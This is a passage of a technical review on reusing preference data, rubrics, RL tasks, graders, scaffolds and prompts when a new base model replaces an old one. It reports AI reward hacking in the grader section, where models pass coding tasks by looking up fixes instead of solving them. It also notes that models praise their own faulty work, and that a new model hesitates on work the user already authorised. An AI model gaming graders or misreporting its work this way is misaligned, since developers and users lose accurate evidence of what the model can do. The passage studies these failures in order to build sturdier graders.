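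*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how to use a stored rubric with a new model that reads images. The model in training writes several answers to each stored instruction, so every answer is on-policy even though the instructions and criteria are old. A judge gives each criterion no credit, half credit or full credit three times, and the program takes the median. The resulting scores determine which answers become pairs.

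Rubrics can also become outdated, though more slowly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, warn that criteria drawn from particular answers inherit the biases of those answers and may not generalise. A rubric made from a weak model's pairs might reward avoiding errors that its successor never makes. A criterion that every answer meets no longer helps to tell the answers apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) handles this by rewriting rubrics from the current model's attempts during training and dropping those that don't distinguish between answers.

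*C2* (2026) found that a reward model judged less accurately with rubrics it had written itself, but that rubrics from a model four times larger helped. Liu and Wang add that a rubric system that agrees more often with human preferences doesn't necessarily train a better model. Checking whether a rubric system reproduces the old labels is therefore a useful filter, but the developer still has to test the successor model trained with it.

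### What to relabel and what to buy again

Human preference comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a team can't always postpone a delivery until the next base model is ready. It may then pay for judgements on answers from a model it is about to replace.

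For most old prompts, a developer can replace the answers and labels by machine:

1. Keep the standalone questions, and swap old conversations for recent ones.
2. Have the successor write several answers to each prompt.
3. Score them with stored rubrics and a current judge, or with a reward model retrained from the successor on the old pairs.
4. Have people compare a sample of the new answers, and measure how often the machine agrees with them.
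5. Buy more human comparisons for the kinds of prompt where agreement is poor.

The fourth step needs careful labelling. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested reward models against one randomly chosen annotator, training seemed to raise the accuracy of the version that scores each answer separately by at most about one point. On pairs where all three agreed, it raised accuracy by about four points. A developer with a limited budget should therefore buy several judgements per pair for the test set, since single judgements were good enough for training.

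Machine labels are most reliable where one answer is clearly better. The reward model in *CROCO* picked the better answer 88.2% of the time on a benchmark covering 23 languages, while the best of Meta's reward models for engaging conversation reached about 75% on its own data. A developer most needs to buy new human judgements for the new model's own answers to questions of taste and for any behaviour the old model never showed.

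## Reusing reinforcement learning environments, tasks and graders

Demonstrations and preference pairs lose value partly because they contain text from earlier models. A reinforcement learning task gives the model a problem and scores its attempt, so each new base model learns from its own attempts. Tasks should therefore be among the most portable products of post-training. They still stop being useful eventually, mostly because the successor is better than the model they were made for.

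### One coding task from start to finish

In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 4,567 tasks for agents that use the command line. For one task, a language model turned a Stack Overflow question about converting a date in Java into a small broken project. The project's program should read a file of events and write a report of how many fell in each month, but it crashes, and the counts may still be wrong after the crash is fixed.

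The environment is a container (a packaged copy of an operating system) that holds Java, the broken program and the event file. The agent types commands and the container returns their output. The prompt states the goal, and the grader is a set of tests that check whether the program finishes without an error, whether the report exists and whether the counts are right.

Shen and colleagues check each grader by requiring every test to fail if the agent does nothing and to pass after a reference solution has run. Neither check involves the model that will later train on the task. The environment works with any model that can issue commands, whatever its tokenizer or architecture.

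### The same tasks on another model

Shen and colleagues trained two unrelated models on their tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, rose from 40% to 43%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so part of that gain may be noise. The team had tuned the difficulty of many tasks to Qwen3-8B, which may explain some of the difference between the gains, although base models also respond differently to the same training. Nobody built a new set of tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from new tasks the reused ones would retain.

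Companies reuse environments. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that a replica website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. They describe the replicas as one-time purchases that developers reuse for future models, and say that developers use saved attempts in mid-training. But they also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. Some of this reuse may therefore have been between models that shared a base, which is easier than reuse on a new base.

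According to Barber and Denain, one computer-use environment may support hundreds of tasks, so a developer can write harder ones for the same environment once a model has mastered the existing ones. Coding environments more often contain a single task, which leaves little to reuse after the model has mastered it.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model attempts a task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

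advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing problem for strong models trained on older datasets.

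For a task with pass rate p, the chance that n independent attempts include both a pass and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table also gives the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), which measures how much the attempts differ on average.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result, 64 attempts | Chance of a mixed result, 8 attempts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | nearly 1 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
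| 0.70 | nearly 1 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

If a successor raises the pass rate from 30% to 99%, nearly half the groups of 64 attempts still contain both passes and failures, but the reward variance is 21 times smaller. The model may not learn much from these mixed groups either. A single failure among 64 attempts has an advantage of −7.9, while each success has only 0.13. If a slow server caused the failure, the update mostly penalizes the model for an accident.

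Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested moving on to harder tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula explains the minimum, since about a quarter of 64-attempt groups contain no success at a 2% pass rate. A 70% task gives the same variance as a 30% one, so the reason for the upper limit is probably that the model is still improving and will soon find the task too easy.

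Published recipes use similar limits. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes keeping problems that a model solved in one to four of eight attempts, *VeriGraph* (2026) gives a pass-rate range of 10% to 80%, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires at least two successes and two failures. The VeriGraph and Turing teams measured pass rates on the model being trained, so their recipes require new measurements for a new base model. The INTELLECT-2 team also measured pass rates on the model being trained in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, then used that model to filter the data for INTELLECT-2.

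How much filtering helps seems to depend on the original set. The INTELLECT-2 team found that rewards barely rose until it removed problems that were too easy or too hard. But *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that, before training, selecting prompts with mixed outcomes changed GRPO's test score by no more than a point. GRPO already ignores groups of attempts with identical outcomes, although the developer still pays to generate them. Those groups made up 26–29% of the total in the first 25 training steps and 61–70% in the last 25.

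A single run can therefore use up much of a task set for the model being trained. But the successor base model hasn't been through that run, so some tasks that the old model always solves after training may still be useful early in the successor's training. The relevant pass rate for choosing tasks is the successor's, measured just before its reinforcement learning begins.

### Getting more from tasks that are too easy

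Liang and colleagues tried to restore differences between attempts by changing how the model samples them. Half of the attempts in each group used ordinary sampling. In the other half, the model began normally, then picked each next token at random from the few plausible ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model already scored 82.5% on the test portion. Its score on the much harder AIME 2025 rose from 21.5% to 26.6% with ordinary GRPO and to 41.7% with the mixed sampling.

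*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports better results from adding constructed wrong answers to groups in which every attempt succeeded. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this worked more reliably than changing the reward statistics or imitating a teacher's solutions.

A developer can also rank the correct answers by quality. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) selected questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved in all eight attempts. On long sums, training on answers ranked by how certain the model was raised accuracy from 10.6% to 29.3%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

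Results on GSM8K's school mathematics were less consistent. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5% when a stronger model ranked the answers for DPO. It fell to 55.4% when the model ranked its own answers and was trained with another method. Ranking by certainty helped the base model but not the post-trained version. The saturated questions were still useful, but the developer needed a better judge to benefit from them reliably.

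### When a task stops being too hard

A stronger base model also makes some previously impossible tasks useful. Suppose, as a simplification, that the successor's odds of passing each task, p/(1 − p), are ten times its predecessor's, and that a developer keeps tasks with pass rates between 2% and 70%.

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Kept for the old model? | Kept for the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
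| 0.5% | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| 5% | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 81% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 94% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 99% | No | No |

In this example, the successor can use tasks that the old model passed between about 0.2% and 19% of the time. Many of these would have looked impossible for the old model, because at a pass rate of 0.5%, 64 attempts contain no success about 73% of the time. A developer who deletes every task with no success would lose many tasks that the next model needs.

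*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral AI dealt with this problem:

1. Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times, and the team removed those it never solved or solved too often.
2. The team used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.
3. The new model graded the whole original set again, including the problems removed in the first step.

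The team considered the second pass crucial because the weaker model would have caused it to discard valuable hard problems.

Pass rates from other models can reduce the work of selecting problems, but they don't replace new measurements. The public Skywork-OR1 dataset records how difficult each problem was for particular models. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes using those records to select 6,702 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model rarely solved. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes first selecting problems by another model's pass rates, then testing them on the model to be trained. Even a model's own pass rates can become outdated during training. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), many prompts that looked suitable based on past results had become fairly easy for the current model.

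Partial credit is another way to use hard tasks. Shen and colleagues rewarded the fraction of tests an agent passed, with a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. The developer can do this without waiting for a stronger base model, but each test then has to measure real progress.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of a task set that remains useful when a new base model arrives. The nearest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who ran four models on their tasks, ranging from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, and found a broad range of difficulty even for the strongest. Measuring how many tasks remain useful would mean running the same filter on an old base model and its successor, then counting how many tasks left the useful range and how many entered it.

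### Graders that worked for the old model

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of an environment was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might search online for the solution or find the fix in a later version of the code left in the repository. Founders described many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Reward hacking remained the main concern even though models had become better at not cheating.

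A grader can seem sound for years because the old model rarely found its flaw. Suppose the old model finds a loophole in one attempt out of 10,000 and its successor in one out of 100. Over 64 attempts, the chance of at least one exploit rises from 0.6% to 47%. If all the other attempts fail, the exploit gets an advantage of 7.9 and training strongly reinforces it. These rates are invented, and the interviews don't provide real ones, but they show why the absence of exploits with the old model is weak evidence that a task is safe for the new one.

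Stronger models can also reveal graders that reject correct work. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes running each task 16 times on both a weaker and a stronger Qwen model. When the stronger model always failed, the reference answer was often wrong. Mistral's team removed problems where most attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This catches bad labels, but it could also discard good problems on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

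In tasks that run code, the grader may check for something that the prompt never mentions. If the same model wrote the reference solution and the tests, both may contain the same unstated assumption, so the solution can pass without exposing the fault. Shen and colleagues therefore had a separate agent read the prompt, tests and command logs whenever every attempt at a task failed. The agent found 94 faulty tasks, about 2%, and the team kept the tasks that were merely hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar checks, along with filters for answers that a model could guess from the prompt.

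If only the grader is flawed, the prompt and environment may still be usable. A developer may also want a more demanding grader for a stronger model. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same unit tests, but some reflect better engineering choices. If all the successor's attempts pass the tests, adding a rubric for those choices could make their scores differ again.

### Changes in tools and working methods

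A container with fixed software versions still runs after the tools outside it have changed, and a replica website still works after the real site's layout changes. A model trained on either may become skilled at using interfaces that no longer exist. Unlike saturation, this problem won't show up in the pass rate.

Tasks can also become outdated when working methods change. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (July 2026) that a good coding task should now involve directing subagents, other agents that handle parts of the work. They say this way of working did not exist seven months earlier. They recommend a steady supply of recordings of people doing their jobs. This is one example from industry analysts and does not measure how quickly tasks become outdated.

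Barber and Denain heard of a similar shift from isolated bug fixes to environments with the issue trackers and editors that programmers use. A developer could reuse an old repository in such an environment, but would have to build the rest of it. General skills such as reading an error message should stay useful longer than knowledge of where a button is, so an outdated task may still be useful.

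### What reuse saves

Reuse leaves the cost of training untouched. GRPO compares attempts by the current model, so the successor has to make its own.

The figure of $2,400 in compute per task comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts per task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

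They then assumed five runs, which gives $2,400. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and they were arguing that laboratories should spend more on them.

The five runs are an assumed number that covers research and production runs, not five successive base models. The length of 500,000 tokens was a forecast, made in August 2025, for the following year. The estimated average for advanced tasks at the time was around 100,000 tokens, or $96 per run. The calculation used the price xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. That price represents what a company could have earned by selling the same compute, which may be well above what the compute costs the company.

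The table shows the cost ratio at $480 per run, excluding the cost of checking and repairing old tasks. The first two prices are the ends of the range that Barber and Denain report.

| Price of a new task | Saved by reuse | Cost ratio, one run on the successor | Cost ratio, five runs on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

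Reusing 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each saves $5 million, though a single training run still costs $2.4 million. Testing each task eight times to see whether it suits the new base model adds $300,000, which is a small price for avoiding 64 attempts at each task the model can't learn from.

Barber and Denain's prices come from a small, informal study. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at companies that build environments, newer AI laboratories and leading ones. Four others only reviewed the findings. The price range came from several interviewees, some of whom sell environments, and not from a survey of what laboratories paid, so it is useful only as a rough guide. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so the terms of a sale may account for part of the range.

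Later reports give higher prices. Kan and colleagues write that leading laboratories will pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. They add that Mechanize pays its engineers at least $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $7,700 in pay per task. According to a Chinese account by 许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts on a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded the same month put the best coding tasks above $10,000 and the laboratories' combined 2026 budgets for this kind of data above $10 billion.

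Higher prices make reuse more attractive, but compute remains a larger expense. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers much more than reinforcement learning. Longer attempts would also make each run more expensive. Shen and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V4-Flash up to 500,000 tokens of context and 200 steps per task in their tests, although these are limits, not typical lengths.

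### Generating tasks to fit the new model

A developer can also keep the software that makes tasks and rerun it for each base model. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project. The pipeline keeps a task only if some tests fail before the programmer's fix and pass after it, and the fix breaks nothing else. About 5% of the changes, or 21,336, become tasks. The same software can process newer code later, but it can't make the bugs harder.

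Shen and colleagues' system adjusts the difficulty of existing tasks by running the current model on each one and asking a language model to change the task according to the result. Tasks with a pass rate above 50% get extra constraints or steps. Tasks that the current model passes less often get a new setting or different tools at about the same difficulty. If the current model never fully solves a task but passes some of its tests, the system removes steps. Each new task goes through the usual checks, and the current model tries it.

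A stronger successor mostly needs harder tasks, but making tasks harder worked less well than making them easier. For 505 simplified tasks, the median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38%, and 77% of the tasks moved in the intended direction. For 143 tasks meant to be harder, the median fell only from 83% to 69%, and 60% moved in the intended direction.

Some environments have a built-in difficulty setting. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this rule for design tasks:

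new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (success rate − 0.5)

With β set to 2, the difficulty rises from 4 to 4.75 when a model succeeds in seven of eight attempts. The system then mixes tasks at levels 4 and 5 to approximate that value. It temporarily retires an environment if the difficulty stops rising, if the model keeps failing, or if the difficulty stays at the highest level for five steps. Such an environment could adapt to a successor model without a new filter, until that model masters the highest level.

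Other systems use different signals to adjust task difficulty. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVE, which moves to harder problems once the model does well enough at the current difficulty limit, and GenEnv, which rewards a task generator for keeping the success rate near a target. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that also uses the reasons for failure. When an agent failed every attempt at a computer task, a reward model identified two mistakes, and the system added hints about them to the prompt. When a text game was too easy for an agent, the system replaced the object the agent had to find with a rarer one.

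It is unclear whether generated tasks can replace purchased ones for the strongest models. Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells carefully built tasks, argue that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker training signals, so they waste expensive compute. This view suits their business, but the successes above don't refute it. Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write tasks for far weaker models, and a leading laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to write them. People also struggle to write tasks for leading models. Kan and colleagues report that experts asked to invent a hard enough task often produce something contrived, with instructions that no real user would write.

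## Reusing scaffolds and prompts

A scaffold sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), a list of tools and the history so far. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop doesn't depend on the model's architecture or tokenizer, so a developer can put a new model into an old scaffold by changing the model name in the code.

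A scaffold's interface to the new model may need small changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the model name first, then other settings to check. For instance, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, and it can use tools only through the newer of OpenAI's two programming interfaces.

A scaffold that still runs may help the new model less than it helped the old one. The new model may no longer need the help, or the instructions may correct habits it doesn't have. Its developer may also have trained it inside a different scaffold.

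### A scaffold moved to a newer Claude

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The first version had one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent read logs of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. Every agent in the search on SWE-bench Verified used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

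The best scaffold could view part of a file, edit by replacing text, and attempt a task several times and have a model choose among the attempts. The researchers then ran two other models in both the original scaffold and the best one.

| Model | Original scaffold | Best scaffold | Gain | Share of the first model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 1 |
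| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (its successor) | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 1.35 |
| o3-mini (from OpenAI) | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 0.33 |

On this measure, the whole gain remained after the upgrade to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a third of it remained after the move to o3-mini. The researchers didn't repeat the search with the new models, so F is missing and the last column isn't retention.

The 1.35 probably overstates how well the scaffold transferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is stronger than its predecessor but did no better in the original scaffold, which suggests that the original scaffold suited it badly. The search also used the benchmark's tasks to pick the best agent, so some of the agent's features may be specific to those tasks and help any model on them. Making several attempts also takes extra compute, which would help most models.

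### Other scaffolds found by automated search

An earlier system, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), had a language model write new agents as code. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agents still beat the baselines when other models ran them.

Several 2026 projects report similar results with newer models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex raised that model's Terminal-Bench score by 8.4 points and the scores of six other models by an average of 10.0 points, ranging from 3.8 for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/36, so the test may have had as few as 36 tasks, and a typical gain may be only three more tasks solved. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold found with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a scaffold tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from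 30.0% to 35.6%, while scaffolds from two rival search methods added 1.4 and 0.2 points.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more scaffolds in *VERSE* and found much less transfer. They used separate tasks for the search, for choosing the best version and for the final test. They then tested ten scaffolds, all developed with one smaller model, on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average effect was close to zero, and on DeepSeek eight of the ten scored below the plain scaffold. The scaffold from their full method had raised the original model from 28.7% to 33.0%. It raised DeepSeek only from 28.1% to 28.7%, which is 0.14 of the original model's gain, and lowered Qwen from 13.9% to 12.7%. Each DeepSeek score has a standard error of two to three points, so the true gain on DeepSeek could easily be zero.

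One of the ten did transfer well, raising Qwen's score from 13.9% to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues compared the records of all 108 test tasks to find out why. In the plain scaffold, Qwen wrote every edit as a shell command. Mistakes with quotation marks ruined the edit on eight tasks that Qwen then solved with the new scaffold, which had an editing tool that bypassed the shell. Fixes therefore seem to transfer when they address mistakes that many models make, rather than one model's quirks.

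*Reinforcement Building* (2026), a paper on agents for software security, compares a reused scaffold with one built for the new model, which most of these tests don't do. Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from a scaffold built for another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and 32.2 points from one built for itself, so retention was 0.76. But the Muse-Glimmer scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points. Building a new scaffold took only a few hundred training attempts, so a developer has little reason to risk such a loss by reusing an old one untested.

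*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) splits the cost of an automatically designed agent into a fixed design cost and a cost per use. An agent found through a more expensive search must be used more to recover the fixed cost. If each new model needs its own scaffold, the developer has to recover that cost before the next model arrives.

Continuing an old search on the new model may reduce that cost. In Wang's experiment, the best scaffold from a continued search scored 22.8% on Qwen and 33.0% on DeepSeek after two more rounds, compared with 17.9% and 24.4% for the best scaffold from a fresh search. But this compares the best of ten continued searches with the best of two fresh ones. Both fresh searches on DeepSeek also ended below the plain scaffold, so two rounds were probably too few for a fair comparison.

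### Gains the new model already has

When a scaffold adds nothing to a new model, the gain may have failed to transfer, or the new model may already have it built in. The developer can usually tell which by running the old and new models in a plain scaffold. The scores below are invented.

| Outcome | Old model, plain | Old model, with scaffold | New model, plain | New model, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
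| The gain transfers | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| The gain fails to transfer | 40 | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| The gain is built in | 40 | 60 | 61 | 61 |

The surviving share is zero in both lower rows. If the gain failed to transfer, the developer is 18 points worse off than before the upgrade and needs a new scaffold. If the gain is built into the new model, the developer has lost nothing and can delete the old scaffold. Wang's DeepSeek result looks like a failure to transfer, because DeepSeek's plain score of 28.1% was no better than the original model's 28.7%.

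A high score without the scaffold doesn't prove that the gain is built into the new model, because the model may have improved in other ways and still have the weakness the scaffold was meant to correct. A more direct check is to remove one part of the scaffold at a time and see whether the old failure returns.

Developers can also deliberately train a scaffold's gains into a model's weights. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts inside a scaffold and then removing the scaffold. How well this works depends on the model's size. The resulting gain is as hard to move to a new base model as any other weight change, but a developer who keeps the scaffold can repeat the procedure on the new model.

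### Prompts tuned to another model

How well a prompt works can depend heavily on the model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues on the order of the examples in a prompt. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another. Rankings of prompts by performance had a correlation of only 0.05 between a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model.

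Newer tests use automated search to find a good prompt for one model, then give it unchanged to others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers raised accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt found for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, including the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 14.5% to 17.6%. The prompt found for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain of any prompt on its original model, but it hurt five of the seven others. A large gain on the old model therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt will carry over, perhaps because the prompt corrects mistakes particular to that model.

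*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measures how well prompts meant to make a model's creative answers more varied transfer to other models. On Qwen3-1.7B, prompts found with Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B produced 64–67% of the diversity gain and 79–83% of the novelty gain of prompts found with Qwen3-1.7B itself. Prompts found with Qwen3-1.7B also helped two larger Qwen3 models, which is closer to what happens in an upgrade.

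Trimming a prompt to the minimum one model needs can make it less portable. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), example prompts shortened for one model usually worked on the other five models tested. But one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B, with random sampling turned off, failed on all five.

Most of these experiments move prompts between unrelated models. Moving them to an upgraded model in the same family may be easier, but there is little evidence for this. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a small model trained to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its prompts raised the score of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80% on one kind of bracket-matching problem.

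### Several models in several scaffolds

Companies also improve their scaffolds by hand over successive releases. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much difference a whole production scaffold makes. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool runs shell commands. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because a model's score varies between runs.

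No scaffold was best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating a run also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. The seven models included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the experiment covers a real upgrade. Each number in the table comes from one run.

| Tasks passed out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
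|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

OpenCode went from last place to first when the model changed. Its deficit with the old model was only a few tasks in one run, so it could be luck. With the new model, its lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank to under two points on 445 other tasks. A developer should compare scaffolds again after an upgrade, with enough tasks and repeated runs to distinguish real differences from luck.

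A few pairings showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger task set. One likely reason is that OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. A successor that wrote shorter replies might not have this problem.

Old scaffolds can also keep working. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its usual total. This supports reuse, but it also means that a year of work on the scaffold made no visible difference for this model. However, a test of 45 tasks would often miss a difference of ten points.

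Mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as the two full products, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19% with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original two-tool scaffold. Newer models may already be able to do much of what the Darwin Gödel Machine's search had to discover. The scaffolds and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other benchmarks also find that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the spread among eight models was 5.2 times the spread among four scaffolds. It's less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On one measure, stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but the correlation was +0.16 on a measure that counted only tasks with full credit.

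An unnecessary scaffold still costs money. Liu and Han found that, with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest but did not detectably increase the number of tasks passed. Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sent 800.

### Models trained inside one scaffold

Post-training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on recordings from OpenHands, an open coding scaffold, scored well in OpenHands and much worse in others. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed no such gap. The DCAS researchers attribute much of the gap to the way each scaffold structures planning. When they fine-tuned a model on a small set of recordings that included planning, it improved in scaffolds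 it hadn't trained in.

Developers who reuse old recordings to train a successor may therefore also teach it the conventions of an old scaffold. A company such as Cursor, which trains its Composer models in its own scaffold, can keep model and scaffold matched. Customers who run a model in their own scaffolds don't have that control.

Broadly trained models may be less affected. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, within the range of its scores in the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

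Some developers now vary the scaffold during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across many small scaffolds with different prompts, tools and ways of managing the history. In *Harness-S* (2026), a version of Qwen3.5-4B was trained with several variants of one scaffold. It still outscored versions trained with other methods when tested in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it hadn't trained in, but it scored lower there than in its original scaffold.

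### Developers' accounts of removing parts

Model companies have described which parts of their own scaffolds they removed when a new model arrived, and why those parts had become unnecessary. These accounts rely on internal tests and engineers' judgement, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons. In one, an engineer at Anthropic describes a scaffold for building whole applications over several hours.

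| Part of the scaffold | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the history and starting a fresh agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished early when it neared its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Building one feature at a time | Models lost track of long projects | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| A separate agent that tests the application | Models praised their own faulty work | Reduced to checks at the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
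| A planning agent | Models started without a specification and built too little | Kept |

The engineer first simplified the scaffold drastically but couldn't match its earlier performance, so he then removed one part at a time. The testing agent still helped with work at the edge of what Opus 4.6 could do alone, but was unnecessary for easier work. Whether a gain is already built into the model can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

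Prompts have shrunk too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, the old prompt strictly limited code comments, which prevented bad comments from older models but was sometimes wrong. Anthropic replaced the limits with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

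OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests, while using 41–66% fewer tokens. An old instruction to be concise can make GPT-5.6's answers too short, because the model is already briefer than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often specify each step because earlier models needed more help.

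New models can need extra instructions as well. GPT-6 Astra asks more questions than its predecessors, so OpenAI suggests adding an instruction to continue work the user has already authorised. The model is also more sensitive to instructions in stored files, and conflicting instructions can make it stop early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files, including ones that caused no trouble before.

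Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service designed on the assumption that scaffolds will keep changing. The service stores each session's record outside the control loop and calls every tool through the same simple interface, so Anthropic can replace the loop for a new model without rebuilding the rest.

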